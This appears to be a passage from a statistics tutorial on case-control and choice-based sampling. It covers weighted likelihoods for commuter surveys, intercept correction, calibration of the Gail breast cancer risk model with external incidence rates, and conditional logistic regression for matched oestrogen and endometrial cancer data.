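The probit model, a common alternative, does not have this property. It sets the probability of disease to Φ(α + βx), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. At the assumed prevalence of 0.001, the risks of 0.06% and 0.34% correspond to z values of −3.24 and −2.71, so the population slope is 0.53. The sample shares of 13.5% and 46.8% correspond to −1.10 and −0.08, so the sample slope is 1.02. Sampling nearly doubles the probit slope, whereas the logistic slope is 1.73 in both the population and the sample.

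Probit models can still be useful with case-control data if the analyst accounts for the sampling. Breslow and colleagues cite a 1997 result by Daniel Rabinowitz that adding a multiplicative intercept to such a model gives efficient estimates. If the true relationship is not logistic, even a logistic model's slopes depend on the mix of cases and controls. Weighting by the sampling fractions is one way to address this.

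### Why one sample cannot give the intercept

The prevalence τ has to be assumed because the Brittany data show only how drinking is distributed among cases and among controls. Light drinkers make up 52.0% of the cases and 85.9% of the controls, and the logarithm of the ratio of these shares is −0.50. In the model, this equals α − log[τ/(1 − τ)], where α is the intercept. A prevalence of 0.001 with an intercept of −7.41 gives this value, and so does a prevalence of 0.01 with an intercept of −5.10. A larger study would estimate the −0.50 more precisely but would not separate α from τ.

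In *Combining case-control studies for identifiability and efficiency improvement in logistic regression* (2021), Tang, Lin and colleagues proved that two or more case-control studies together can sometimes identify the intercepts. They considered studies of different diseases, such as hepatitis and fibrosis, in populations with the same distribution of predictors. For each disease, that distribution is a mixture of the distributions among cases and controls, in proportions τ and 1 − τ, where τ is the prevalence. A single study is consistent with any value of τ, and each value implies a different predictor distribution for the population. A second study, of another disease, allows a different set of distributions. If only one distribution belongs to both sets, it determines both prevalences and therefore both intercepts.

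This can work when the slopes differ between the diseases. It fails when the studies have the same slopes and the same intercept, so splitting one study in two does not help, as both halves are consistent with the same populations. If the predictors have no effect on one of the diseases, its intercept remains unknown, because its cases and controls have the same distribution of predictors at any prevalence. Tang and colleagues also assume continuous predictors, and a single yes-or-no exposure would not be enough. When the conditions hold, pooling the studies also gives more precise estimates of the slopes than analysing them separately.

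The method is unlikely to be practical for rare diseases. If the habits of cases and controls stayed the same, raising the prevalence of oesophageal cancer from 0.001 to 0.002 would change the expected share of heavy drinkers in the population by only about 0.03 percentage points. The estimate of that share from the 775 controls has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. Even a rough count of cases from a cancer registry would provide far more information about the intercept.

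## Commuter travel surveys: weighting by sampling fraction

Transport planners need to forecast how a new station or a higher fare would change the number of people who take the train. By the 1970s, economists were doing this with models of mode choice, which give the probability that a traveller will choose the train, car or bus, depending on the time and cost of each. Fitting such a model takes data on people who chose each mode. If 10% of commuters use the train, interviewers who call at random homes must interview about 5,000 commuters to find 500 train users. *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples* (Manski and Lerman, 1977) observes that it is often cheaper to interview train users at the station and drivers in the car park.

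Economists call this choice-based sampling, a case-control design in which train users are the cases and drivers are the controls. Manski and Lerman expected it to be useful wherever people who have made the same choice gather, as students do in schools and patients do in clinics. The difficulty is that the survey selects people by the choice the model is meant to explain. To forecast passenger numbers, planners also need the probabilities themselves, not just the odds ratio.

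*The acceptance of modal innovation* (Bierlaire, Axhausen and Abay, 2001) used a Swiss survey from the 1990s to study demand for Swissmetro, a proposed underground magnetic levitation line between the main cities. The survey team interviewed 470 rail travellers. Finding enough long-distance drivers through a household or telephone survey was impractical, so the team filmed number plates on the motorways and recorded 10,529 relevant ones. The central licensing agency agreed to send questionnaires to up to 10,000 of the owners. Because rail and car travellers were recruited separately, their relative numbers in the data did not reflect how the Swiss travelled.

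### The weighted likelihood

Manski and Lerman's solution was to count each person in proportion to the number of people they represent. Let πᵢ be the model's probability that person i takes the train. An ordinary logistic regression maximizes the sum of log πᵢ over the train users and log(1 − πᵢ) over the drivers. The weighted version maximizes

log L = w₁ Σ log πᵢ (train users) + w₀ Σ log(1 − πᵢ) (drivers),

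with w₁ = τ/ȳ and w₀ = (1 − τ)/(1 − ȳ). As before, τ is the share of cases in the population and ȳ is their share in the sample.

This works because the train users at the station are a random sample of all train users, and likewise for the drivers. The average of log πᵢ among the sampled train users therefore estimates the average among all train users. Train users are a fraction ȳ of the sample, so multiplying by τ/ȳ gives them a total weight of τ, their share of the population. The same holds for drivers. The weighted log-likelihood per person therefore estimates the one the planners would have calculated from the whole population, and in a large sample the same coefficients maximize both.

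Suppose 10% of commuters take the train and the other 90% drive, and the survey interviews 500 of each. The weights are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for train users and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for drivers. The only predictor is whether a person works near a station.

| Workplace | Train users | Drivers | Train share | Weighted train users | Weighted drivers | Weighted train share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near a station | 400 | 200 | 66.7% | 80 | 360 | 18.2% |
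| Elsewhere | 100 | 300 | 25.0% | 20 | 540 | 3.6% |
| All | 500 | 500 | 50.0% | 100 | 900 | 10.0% |

The odds ratio is 6 with or without the weights, but only the weighted shares can be used in a forecast. If the population has 100,000 commuters, the sampling fractions are 1 in 20 for train users and 1 in 180 for drivers, so the inverse-probability weights are 20 and 180. These are 100 times the weights above and give the same estimates.

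In *Alternative Sampling Procedures for Calibrating Disaggregate Choice Models* (1976), Lerman and Manski noted that existing logit programs could apply the method after minor revisions, which made it practical to use on-board surveys and roadside interviews.

The weights correct only for selection based on the commuter's travel choice, so selection that also depends on the predictors can still bias the slopes. For example, interviewers who spend one morning at a station are five times as likely to meet someone who commutes five days a week as someone who commutes once a week.

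### Why the standard errors need correcting

An ordinary program treats the weights as counts of people. In the example, it would calculate the variance of the log odds ratio as 1/80 + 1/360 + 1/20 + 1/540, or 0.067, and the standard error as 0.26. The interviewers actually spoke to 400, 200, 100 and 300 people, so the variance is 0.021 and the standard error is 0.14. With weights of 20 and 180, the same program would report a standard error of 0.026.

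The sandwich variance, also called the robust variance, solves this problem. It is

V = A⁻¹BA⁻¹, where A = Σ wᵢπᵢ(1 − πᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ and B = Σ wᵢ²(yᵢ − πᵢ)²xᵢxᵢᵀ.

Here xᵢ is the column of person i's predictors, including a 1 for the intercept, and yᵢ is 1 for a train user and 0 for a driver. A measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves at its maximum, and B measures how much people's contributions vary. In a random sample with a correct model, A and B are equal on average, and V reduces to A⁻¹, which ordinary programs report. Weighting breaks this equality because a weight of 1.8 multiplies a driver's contribution to A by 1.8 but the contribution to B by 3.24.

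For people who work near a station, the fitted probability is 0.182. A is then 440 × 0.182 × 0.818, or 65.5, and B is 400 × 0.04 × 0.818² + 200 × 3.24 × 0.182², or 32.1. Dividing B by A² gives V = 0.0075, which equals 1/400 + 1/200, the variance based on the actual number of interviews. Multiplying all the weights by 100 multiplies A by 100 and B by 10,000, so V stays the same.

Manski and Lerman already knew that the usual standard errors were wrong. In *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, the political scientists King and Zeng (2001) used simulations to show how wrong they can be. They generated datasets of 1,000 observations with about 2.8% events, then discarded up to 90% of the non-events and weighted the rest. The more non-events they discarded, the more biased the usual standard errors became, while those from the sandwich formula stayed close to the correct values.

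### Choice models that are not logistic

In the commuter example, the intercept correction gives the same answer as weighting. The unweighted intercept is log(100/300), or −1.10, and subtracting log 9 gives −3.30, which is log(20/540). King and Zeng report that economists usually credit this correction to a paper by Manski and Lerman, who in turn credit an unpublished comment by the economist Daniel McFadden.

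The correction depends on the logistic form, but transport models often have a different form. A nested logit model groups close substitutes, so a traveller who gives up one option is especially likely to switch to another in the same group. Each option's constant then appears twice in the formula, and choice-based sampling shifts it in only one of those places. Bierlaire, Bolduc and McFadden (2006), in *The estimation of Generalized Extreme Value models from choice-based samples*, measured the resulting bias with the Swissmetro data. They expanded the survey into an artificial population of 507,600 travellers whose choices followed a known nested logit model, and drew 100 samples of 5,000 from it. Train users made up 13.4% of the population and 60% of each sample.

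Without adjustment for the sampling, the coefficient for Swissmetro travel time averaged −0.0042, about half the true value of −0.0081. A planner using it would greatly underestimate how many passengers a faster service would attract. Estimating the relative sampling fractions from the data along with the coefficients gave an average of −0.0080.

Weighting avoids the problem when the population shares are known. The weights for this design would be 0.22 for train users, 3.02 for Swissmetro users and 1.31 for drivers. The weighted likelihood does not require πᵢ to come from a logistic model, so it is equally valid for nested logit or probit. In the Brittany example, weighting would recover the population probit slope of 0.53 instead of the sample slope of 1.02.

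### The cost in precision

Breslow and colleagues proved that when the logistic model is correct, unweighted regression with a corrected intercept is more efficient than weighted regression. The two methods give the same estimates when the only predictor is a yes-or-no variable, so weighting loses no efficiency in that case. With continuous predictors, the loss of efficiency depends on how many there are, how strong their effects are and how unequal the weights are.

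King and Zeng considered the loss small. Alastair Scott was more concerned, probably because he worked with more extreme weights. In *The Analysis of Population-based Case Control Studies*, Scott (2006) mentions a rule of thumb that the largest weight should be no more than ten times the smallest. The commuter survey, with a ratio of 9, just meets it. In a study of meningitis among young children in Auckland, with about 250 cases and 250 controls, the ratio was about 1,000. The weighted estimates were about 50% efficient, so the unweighted method would have needed only half as much data for the same precision. In simulations based on that study, leaving out the population weights also brought the coverage of confidence intervals closer to the intended level.

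If the logistic model is correct, any positive weights for cases and controls give the right slopes in large samples. An error in τ therefore affects only the intercept, as with the intercept correction.

### When the model is wrong

The main argument for weighting is that models are rarely exactly right. If an analyst fits a straight line to log-odds that really follow a curve, weighting estimates the line that the whole population would have given. Without weights, the slope depends on how many cases and controls the investigators sampled. King and Zeng cite Xie and Manski (1989), who found that weighting was somewhat more robust to this kind of error and could do better in large samples. King and Zeng recommend the intercept correction to researchers who are confident of their model, and weighting to others.

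Scott and Wild (2002), in *On the robustness of weighted methods for fitting models to case–control data*, disputed the usual view that weighting is the safer choice. Their examples have one predictor x and a disease that affects 1 person in 400. The log-odds of disease curve so slightly with x that a standard test on 200 cases and 200 controls would detect the curvature only about half the time.

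| True log-odds | Slope with population weights | Slope without weights, equal groups |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ + 2x + 0.3x² | 3.25 | 2.77 |
| β₀ + 4x − 0.6x² | 1.89 | 2.61 |

Each of these slopes is correct for people at some value of x. The slope of the first curve is 2 + 0.6x, which equals 3.25 at x = 2.08 and 2.77 at x = 1.28. At the population average, x = 0, the slope is 2. The weighted line is the maximum-likelihood approximation for the population, but it mainly describes people at high risk, because most of the cases are among them. The unweighted slope is better for an analyst interested in more typical people.

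Weighting may give a worse estimate even when the analyst wants the slope of 3.25. With 200 cases and 200 controls from the first population, Scott reports that weighting was only 16% efficient and had a small-sample bias of 0.24. The weighted slope had a larger mean squared error (variance plus squared bias) than the unweighted slope, even though the unweighted slope estimates 2.77. The curve implies a standard error of about 0.28 for the unweighted slope, so the mean squared errors are roughly 0.08 + 0.48² = 0.31 without weights and 0.48 + 0.24² = 0.53 with them.

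The comparison depends on the sample size. With 100 people in each group, the variances would be at least twice as large, and weighting would do even worse by comparison. With 2,000 in each group, the variances would be about a tenth as large, but the gap of 0.48 between the two slopes would remain. The mean squared errors would then be roughly 0.24 without weights and 0.05 with them.

Scott suggests limiting the weights as a compromise. Using a weight ratio of 10 to 1 instead of 400 to 1 raises efficiency to 70% and reduces the small-sample bias to 0.04, but the slope being estimated is then about halfway between the fully weighted and unweighted slopes.

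### Whether a test can settle the choice

Lumley (2017), in *Robustness of semiparametric efficiency in nearly-true models for two-phase samples*, showed that it is unreliable to test the model first and use weights only if it fits badly. Let ω² be the variance that weighting adds. Weighting has the smaller mean squared error if the squared bias of the unweighted slope exceeds ω². In large samples, Lumley writes this bias as κρω, where κ measures how easy the fault in the model is to detect and ρ measures how directly it affects the slope. Weighting is therefore better when κρ exceeds 1.

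In the worst case, ρ is close to 1, so weighting becomes better once κ exceeds 1. At that point, the most powerful test at the 5% level would detect the fault only 26% of the time. Real tests are weaker because the analyst does not know what kind of fault to look for. Ordinary-looking faults can also come close to the worst case. In simulations, a straight line with a single bend had a ρ of 0.92, and a quadratic curve had about 0.75. The detection rates at break-even for these values are 29% and 38%.

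These results are weaker evidence against the unweighted method than they may seem. Most faults in a model are not close to the worst case, and Lumley's simulations used a normally distributed predictor, which exaggerates the difference between the methods. If the predictor has no effect, weighting loses no efficiency in large samples, so the choice of method matters little when testing for an association. Lumley also accepts that researchers may reasonably prefer a biased but precise estimate in case-control studies, a design they have long experience with.

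Scott advises fitting the model both ways. If the slopes are similar, the analyst can choose by their standard errors. If they differ significantly, the model is wrong, and the analyst should try to improve it, perhaps by adding a curve. If that fails, the analyst has to decide which people the slope should describe.

### Later estimators

Econometricians then looked for methods that, like weighting, work with any choice model but waste less information. In 1981, Manski and McFadden proposed maximizing the probability of each person's choice given that the person is in the sample. For a train user, this is the probability P\* from the Brittany calculation, except that πᵢ can come from any choice model. The sampling fractions become part of the model instead of being used to weight the data. Stephen Cosslett developed fully efficient maximum likelihood methods the same year, and Imbens presented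 an efficient alternative in *An Efficient Method of Moments Estimator for Discrete Choice Models with Choice-Based Sampling* (1992). Imbens also noted that early work such as Manski and Lerman's covered only the case where the population shares are known.

Much of this added complexity is unnecessary for logistic models. Hsieh and colleagues proved in 1985 that, for these models, Manski and McFadden's estimator is the same as ordinary logistic regression with a corrected intercept. King and Zeng proved that Imbens's estimator also reduces to the intercept correction when the intended share of cases in the sample is unknown.

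## Breast cancer: absolute risk from external incidence rates

A woman can learn from a case-control study that having a mother with breast cancer raises her odds of the disease, but she can't learn her own chance of getting it. She needs that absolute risk to decide, for example, whether to take tamoxifen, a drug that helps prevent breast cancer but can cause strokes and blood clots. The Gail model estimates this risk by combining relative risks from case-control data with an incidence rate from a larger population, as Cornfield did for lung cancer. Gail, Brinton and colleagues (1989) introduced the model in *Projecting Individualized Probabilities of Developing Breast Cancer*.

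In *Using Risk Models for Breast Cancer Prevention*, Gail (2013) gave the example of a 40-year-old woman who had her first period at 14 and has no children. She has never had a breast biopsy, but her mother had breast cancer. According to the model, her chance of a breast cancer diagnosis by age 70 is 11.6%.

### Where the inputs came from

The relative risks come from the Breast Cancer Detection Demonstration Project. This US screening programme involved 280,000 women aged 35 to 74, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Accessible version of the Breast Cancer Risk Assessment Tool*. Gail and colleagues fitted a logistic model to a case-control sample of participants. The model has four risk factors: age at first period, number of biopsies, age at first birth, and number of close relatives with breast cancer. The table shows the odds ratios for the last two.

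| Age at first birth | No affected relatives | One | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 1 | 2.61 | 6.80 |
| 20–24 | 1.24 | 2.68 | 5.78 |
| 25–29, or no children | 1.55 | 2.76 | 4.91 |
| 30 or over | 1.93 | 2.83 | 4.17 |

The woman in Gail's example has a relative risk of 2.76. A first period before age 12 would multiply this by 1.21. A previous biopsy would multiply it by about 1.89 while she is under 50 and by 1.36 from age 50, so a woman's relative risk can change during the prediction period. The model treats these odds ratios as rate ratios, which is reasonable because few women develop breast cancer in any one year.

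The original model's incidence rates also came from the screening programme, so Gail and colleagues thought its predictions were most reliable for women who planned to have an examination about once a year. A later version, model 2, predicts only invasive cancer, which has spread into the surrounding tissue. It uses rates for white women in 1983–87 from SEER, a group of US cancer registries.

### From a population rate to one woman's risk

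The model multiplies each woman's relative risk r by the baseline rate, which is the rate for women with none of the risk factors. A population rate is too high to use as the baseline because it averages over women at every level of risk.

Suppose that 200 of every 100,000 women develop breast cancer in a year, and that 40% of these cases have a relative risk of 1, 40% have 2 and 20% have 4. If everyone had the baseline risk, all the cases with r = 1 would still occur, along with half of those with r = 2 and a quarter of those with r = 4. The share of cases remaining would be 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.65, which is the average of 1/r among the cases. The other 35% is the attributable risk, AR, the share of cases that the risk factors account for. The baseline rate is 200 × 0.65, or 130 per 100,000. In general,

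h₀ = h\* × (average of 1/r among cases) = h\* × (1 − AR),

where h\* is the population rate and h₀ the baseline rate.

To see why this works, let p(r) be the share of women with relative risk r, and let S be the sum of p(r)r over all values of r. The population rate h\* is then h₀S, and women with relative risk r make up a share p(r)r/S of the cases. Multiplying this share by 1/r gives p(r)/S. Since the p(r) add up to 1, the average of 1/r among the cases is 1/S, which equals h₀/h\*.

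| Relative risk | Women | Cases in a year | Rate per 100,000 | Five-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61,540 | 80 | 130 | 0.65% |
| 2 | 30,770 | 80 | 260 | 1.29% |
| 4 | 7,690 | 40 | 520 | 2.57% |

This step uses only the cases, because the controls are needed only to estimate r. It assumes that the cases in the study have the same mix of risk factors as cases in the population the rate comes from.

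The last step projects the rate forward. A woman can develop breast cancer at a given age only if she has not already had it or died of something else. If h₂ is the death rate from other causes, her risk between ages a and a + t is

P = ∫ₐᵃ⁺ᵗ h₀(u) r(u) exp{−∫ₐᵘ [h₀(s) r(s) + h₂(s)] ds} du.

The exponential is the probability that she is alive and free of breast cancer at age u, and h₀(u)r(u) is her rate of developing it then. If the rates are constant and h₁ = h₀r, the formula simplifies to

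P = [h₁ / (h₁ + h₂)] × [1 − e^(−(h₁ + h₂)t)].

For a woman with r = 4, h₁ is 0.0052 a year. If we ignore deaths from other causes, her five-year risk is 1 − e^(−0.026), or 2.57%. A death rate of 1,000 per 100,000, roughly that of women in their early seventies, lowers it only to 2.50%. Over twenty years, the same death rate would reduce her risk from 9.9% to 9.0%.

### Rates that did not fit

Researchers test the model by adding up the predicted risks of all the women in a cohort and dividing by the number who developed cancer. This expected-to-observed ratio is above 1 if the model predicts too many cases. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of performance of the Gail model for predicting breast cancer risk*, collected 24 such studies, including these:

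| Women | Version | Expected-to-observed ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| US prevention trial, 1992–98 | Original | 0.84 (0.73–0.97) |
| US prevention trial, 1992–98 | Model 2 | 1.03 (0.88–1.21) |
| US Women's Health Initiative, 1993–2005 | Model 2 | 0.79 (0.77–0.82) |
| Navarre, Spain, 1996–2005 | Model 2 | 1.46 (1.36–1.56) |
| Zhejiang, China, 2008–14 | Model 2 | 2.09 (1.73–2.52) |
| South Korea, 1999–2004 | Model 2 | 2.46 (2.10–2.87) |
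| South Korea, 1999–2004 | Asian-American | 1.29 (1.11–1.51) |

Costantino, Gail and colleagues (1999) reported the prevention trial results in *Validation studies for models projecting the risk of invasive and total breast cancer incidence*, based on the 5,969 white women in the placebo group. The original model underpredicted most among women aged 60 or over, where the ratio of predicted to observed cases was 0.66.

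Model 2 fitted that trial well but soon went out of date, because breast cancer became more common in the United States during the 1990s. It predicted 13% to 14% too few cases in two other large American cohorts. Replacing its incidence rates with those for 1995–2003, while keeping the relative risks, brought the ratios of predicted to observed cases to 1.03 and 1.01, so the old rates had caused the underprediction.

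The Spanish error had two causes. *Recalibration of the Gail model for predicting invasive breast cancer risk* (Pastor-Barriuso, Ascunce and colleagues, 2013) reports on 54,649 women in Navarre's screening programme, followed for an average of 7.7 years. The Gail model predicted 1,215 invasive cancers, but 835 occurred. The baseline rate in Navarre was 16% lower than the American one, which by itself would give a predicted-to-observed ratio of about 1.19. Most of the remaining factor of 1.23 probably comes from relative risks that were too high for these women. Half of them had no affected relatives and either had their first child at 25 to 29 or had no children. The model assigns this group a relative risk of 1.55, but the Navarre data give 1.24.

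Pastor-Barriuso and colleagues kept the American relative risks but recalibrated the model with local incidence and death rates and the local mix of risk factors among cases. The ratio fell to 1.00. Recalibration also offset much of the error in the relative risks, because relative risks that are too high make 1/r too low among the cases, which lowers the baseline rate. The share of women with a predicted five-year risk above 1.67%, a common threshold for considering preventive drugs, fell from 25.6% to 4.1%.

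Even a local rate can be unsuitable. For ages 45 to 49, the baseline rate derived from the Navarre cancer registry was 157 per 100,000, compared with 111 in the cohort. The registry included tumours found at women's first screening, some of which had been present for years, while the cohort started with women who had no known cancer. Chance may also have contributed to the difference, as the cohort had only 49 cases at those ages.

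In Asia, the main problem was that American rates were too high. The Asian-American version did much better than model 2 in the same Korean women, though it changes the relative risks as well as the rates. In Singapore, it still predicted 2.5 times as many cases as occurred over five years. Rates from women of Asian descent in the United States are evidently not reliable for women in Asia.

Averages across countries can hide such errors. Wang, Huang and colleagues report a pooled ratio of 1.07 for model 2 in European women, but the ratios in individual studies ranged from 0.58 to 2.67.

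### Relative risks that did not fit

A new population rate changes every woman's predicted rate in the same proportion, so it cannot correct relative risks that are too far apart. After recalibration in Navarre, the ratio of predicted to observed cases was still 0.87 in the fifth of women with the lowest predicted risks and 1.13 in the fifth with the highest. *Prospective validation of the NCI Breast Cancer Risk Assessment Tool (Gail Model)* (2018) found a similar problem in 40,000 Australian women, with a ratio of 1.09 overall but 1.65 in the tenth with the highest predicted risks.

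The relative risks can also be too low. At a Manchester clinic for women with a family history of breast cancer, the ratio was 0.69. One likely reason is that the Gail model counts affected relatives but doesn't include the ages at which they fell ill. The BOADICEA model uses a fuller family history. Cochrane's summary of a 2026 review of 45 studies describes its performance in such women as the most balanced of four leading models.

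The largest comparison so far covers 21 cohorts and 1.6 million women. Brantley, Ahearn and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of general-population breast cancer risk prediction models in an international consortium*, tested five models and found average ratios from 0.83 to 1.25. Race-specific incidence rates improved the predictions, but the models often overestimated risk for women with a predicted five-year risk above 3%. All five also did poorly at assigning higher risks to women who developed cancer than to women of similar age who did not, ranking such pairs correctly only 57% to 58% of the time.

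### Updating the inputs

Many newer models use the same method with more risk factors. *Evaluating mammographic density′s contribution to improve a breast cancer risk model* (2025) combines questionnaire answers, 313 genetic variants and breast density. It uses iCARE, software that takes relative risks, incidence rates and death rates from separate sources. iCARE also requires a reference sample showing how common the risk factors are in the population. It divides the population rate by the average r in this sample to get the baseline rate. In the example above, the average r is 1.54, which again gives a baseline rate of 130 per 100,000.

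The two routes agree when the relative risks are correct, but not otherwise. Suppose half of all women have a trait that the model gives a relative risk of 4, although it has no effect. With a population rate of 200, the reference sample gives a baseline of 200/2.5 = 80 and an average predicted rate of 200, which is correct. Among the cases, the average of 1/r is 0.625, which gives a baseline of 200 × 0.625 = 125 and an average predicted rate of 312.5. A reference sample therefore keeps the average predicted rate correct even when the relative risks are wrong, though individual predictions will still be wrong.

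Even a risk score computed from mammograms must be combined with external incidence rates to give an absolute risk. *Validation of a Dynamic Risk Prediction Model Incorporating Prior Mammograms* (2025) used American rates from 2016 to calibrate such a score for women in British Columbia, and 22.5% of them had a predicted five-year risk above 1.7%. That percentage depends on how well the American rates fit Canadian women.

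Another option is to correct the predictions using outcomes from the new population. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) compares several ways to do this using local samples of 100 or 500 people. The simplest changes only the intercept of the log-odds. Another also adds a slope, which could narrow the spread of the predictions where they were too far apart, as in Navarre and Australia. Samples this small would be of little use for breast cancer. About 1.2% of the women in Brantley and colleagues' cohorts developed it within five years, so a sample of 500 would include about six cases, and 30% of samples of 100 would include none.

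If no individual data are available, published averages may help. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) reweights the patients used to build a model so that they resemble a broader population described in meta-analyses. In patients whose bowel cancer had spread to the liver, reweighting helped most when the original patients were least like the new ones.

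### When the outside rate is uncertain

Sometimes researchers can give only a range for the population rate. If it lies between 150 and 250 per 100,000 in the example, the baseline rate lies between 97.5 and 162.5. The five-year risks, ignoring other deaths, are then:

| Relative risk | Lowest risk | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97% | 1.61% |
| 3 | 1.45% | 2.41% |
| 4 | 1.93% | 3.20% |

A woman with r = 4 is above the 1.67% threshold at any rate in the range, and a woman with r = 2 is below it. Only the decision for the woman with r = 3 requires a better estimate of the rate. If some rates in the range are more plausible than others, analysts can give the rate a probability distribution and include that uncertainty in the predictions. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) recommends this for planning a study in a population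 with a different prevalence.

Jun and Lee (2020), in *Causal Inference under Outcome-Based Sampling with Monotonicity Assumptions*, bound the difference in risk that an exposure causes when only a maximum prevalence is known. They assume that the exposure never prevents the outcome, along with other conditions on how exposure arises. The lower bound is zero, and the upper bound is the largest difference consistent with the data at any permitted prevalence. They have to check the whole range because the difference does not always increase with prevalence. With an odds ratio of 4, it peaks at 33 percentage points, when the risks are 33% and 67%, and shrinks as the outcome becomes nearly universal. The maximum prevalence makes the bound useful for a rare disease.

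The answers to some questions hardly depend on the incidence rate. *Retrospective Causal Attribution under Case-Control Sampling* (2026) studies the probability that an exposed person who became a case would not have done so without the exposure. Calculating this probability exactly requires the prevalence, but an approximation for rare outcomes does not. In the simplest setting, with no confounding and an exposure that never prevents the disease, the probability is about 1 − 1/r for a relative risk of r, or 75% when r is 4.

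An outside average of a risk factor can also replace the missing rate. In *Deep non-parametric logistic model with case-control data and external summary information*, Shi, Zheng and Yu (2024) use the fact that the population average μ is a mixture of the average among cases, μ₁, and the average among non-cases, μ₀. The prevalence is therefore

τ = (μ − μ₀) / (μ₁ − μ₀).

They tested the method with a single predictor in simulated populations where 19% to 35% of people were cases. For a disease as rare as breast cancer, the method has the same weakness as Tang and colleagues' method of combining studies. If 20% of cases and 10% of non-cases have an affected relative, overstating the share of all women with an affected relative by just 0.1 percentage points would raise the estimated five-year risk from 1.2% to 2.2%.

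## Oestrogens and endometrial cancer: choosing and matching controls

The methods described so far assume that the controls show how common an exposure is in the population that produced the cases. That assumption was central to a 1970s dispute about oestrogens, which many American women were taking for the symptoms of menopause. Ziel and Finkle (1975), in *Increased risk of endometrial carcinoma among users of conjugated estrogens*, reported that 57% of 94 patients with endometrial cancer, which begins in the lining of the uterus, had used conjugated oestrogens, a common type, compared with 15% of controls of the same age. They estimated that users had 7.6 times the risk of non-users. Other studies soon found similar ratios, but critics argued that oestrogens merely led doctors to find cancers that were already there.

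### The retirement community

Mack, Pike and colleagues (1976), in *Estrogens and endometrial cancer in a retirement community*, found 63 cases of endometrial cancer from 1971 to 1975 among the residents of an affluent community near Los Angeles. They chose four controls for each case from a roster of all the women living there. According to IARC's *Classical Methods of Analysis of Matched Data*, each control was alive and living in the community when the case was diagnosed, which amounts to drawing controls over time from a cohort. She was also within a year of the case's age, had the same marital status and had moved in at about the same time. They excluded women who had had a hysterectomy, because a woman without a uterus cannot develop the disease.

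Evidence of oestrogen use came from medical records, interviews and the local pharmacy. The table shows how many of the 63 sets had each combination of exposed and unexposed women.

| | No controls exposed | One | Two | Three | Four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case had used oestrogens | 3 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 5 | 56 |
| Case had not | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

89% of the cases and 50% of the controls had used oestrogens. Mack and colleagues estimated a risk ratio of 8.0, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5 to 18.1.

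### What matching does to the controls

Matching means choosing controls who resemble the cases in certain respects. It can prevent wasted effort. The Brittany study did not match on age, and its investigators interviewed 115 controls aged 25 to 34 although only one case was that young. Matching can also control for confounders that nobody can measure. Wacholder, Silverman and colleagues (1992), in the third of three papers titled *Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies*, give the example of using a patient's identical twin as the control, which holds genes constant.

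Matching often improves precision only slightly. In the handbook chapter *Case-Control Studies*, Breslow compared matched and unmatched designs, with adjustment for the confounder in both. Even when the confounder multiplied the risk by ten and had an odds ratio of ten with the exposure, failing to match reduced efficiency by no more than 26%. Investigators who match may also have to search for suitable controls and drop cases for whom they find none.

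Investigators still need to adjust for the factors they match on. Matching can even create a distortion that was absent from the population, as in an invented example that Breslow adapts from a textbook. In this example, exposure multiplies the disease rate by five in both men and women, and sex has no effect of its own. About 90% of the men and 10% of the women are exposed. The investigators choose as many male controls as male cases, and as many female controls as female cases.

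| | Exposed cases | Unexposed cases | Exposed controls | Unexposed controls | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 450 | 10 | 414 | 46 | 5.0 |
| Women | 50 | 90 | 14 | 126 | 5.0 |
| Both | 500 | 100 | 428 | 172 | 2.0 |

Most cases are men, because most men are exposed. Matching on sex therefore makes most of the controls men too, and 71% of the controls are exposed although only half the population is. An analysis that ignores sex gives an odds ratio of 2, but one that compares men with men and women with women gives the correct value of 5.

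Ignoring the matching would have made little difference to the estimated odds ratio in the Los Angeles study. Combining all the women into one table gives an odds ratio of (56 × 125) / (7 × 127), or 7.9, so the matching factors evidently had little connection with oestrogen use. An analyst could not have relied on this in advance.

### The conditional likelihood

The natural way to account for the matching is to treat each set as a separate stratum with its own intercept. The model for the Los Angeles data would then have 63 intercepts and one slope. Conditional logistic regression avoids estimating the intercepts by modelling only the probability that the case in a set is the woman who actually fell ill, given the women in the set and given that exactly one of them is a case.

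Consider a set with one case and M controls. Number its members from 0 to M, with 0 for the case, and let xⱼ be the exposure of member j. Her odds of being a case in the sample are e^(α + βxⱼ). The intercept α covers everything the members share, such as their age, and also the log ratio of the sampling fractions. Her probability of being a case is

e^(α + βxⱼ) / [1 + e^(α + βxⱼ)],

and her probability of not being one is 1 / [1 + e^(α + βxⱼ)]. To get the probability that member j is the only case, multiply her probability of being a case by everyone else's probability of not being one. The result is e^(α + βxⱼ) / D, where D is the product of 1 + e^(α + βxₖ) over all the members k of the set. D is the same whichever member is the case.

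The probability that the case is member 0, given that there is exactly one, is her term divided by the sum of all the terms:

e^(α + βx₀) / Σ e^(α + βxⱼ) = e^(βx₀) / Σ e^(βxⱼ).

D and e^α cancel, leaving the slope β as the only parameter. The conditional likelihood is the product of these fractions over all the sets, and the estimate of β is the value that maximizes it.

Any other predictor that has the same value for everyone in a set cancels too. As IARC's *Conditional Logistic Regression for Matched Sets* points out, a study that matches on age therefore cannot estimate the effect of age. It can estimate whether the effect of another predictor changes with age. With one control per case, the odds ratio for a history of gall-bladder disease was 7.0 among women under 70 and 1.5 among older women, though a difference that large could easily have arisen by chance.

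For a yes-or-no exposure with odds ratio ψ = e^β, the formula becomes simpler. If m of the M + 1 members are exposed, the probability that the case is one of them is

mψ / (mψ + M + 1 − m).

In 18 of the Los Angeles sets, two of the five women had used oestrogens, and in 17 of those 18 the case was one of the two. If the drugs had no effect, this would happen in 40% of such sets. With an odds ratio of 8, it would happen in 16/19, or 84%.

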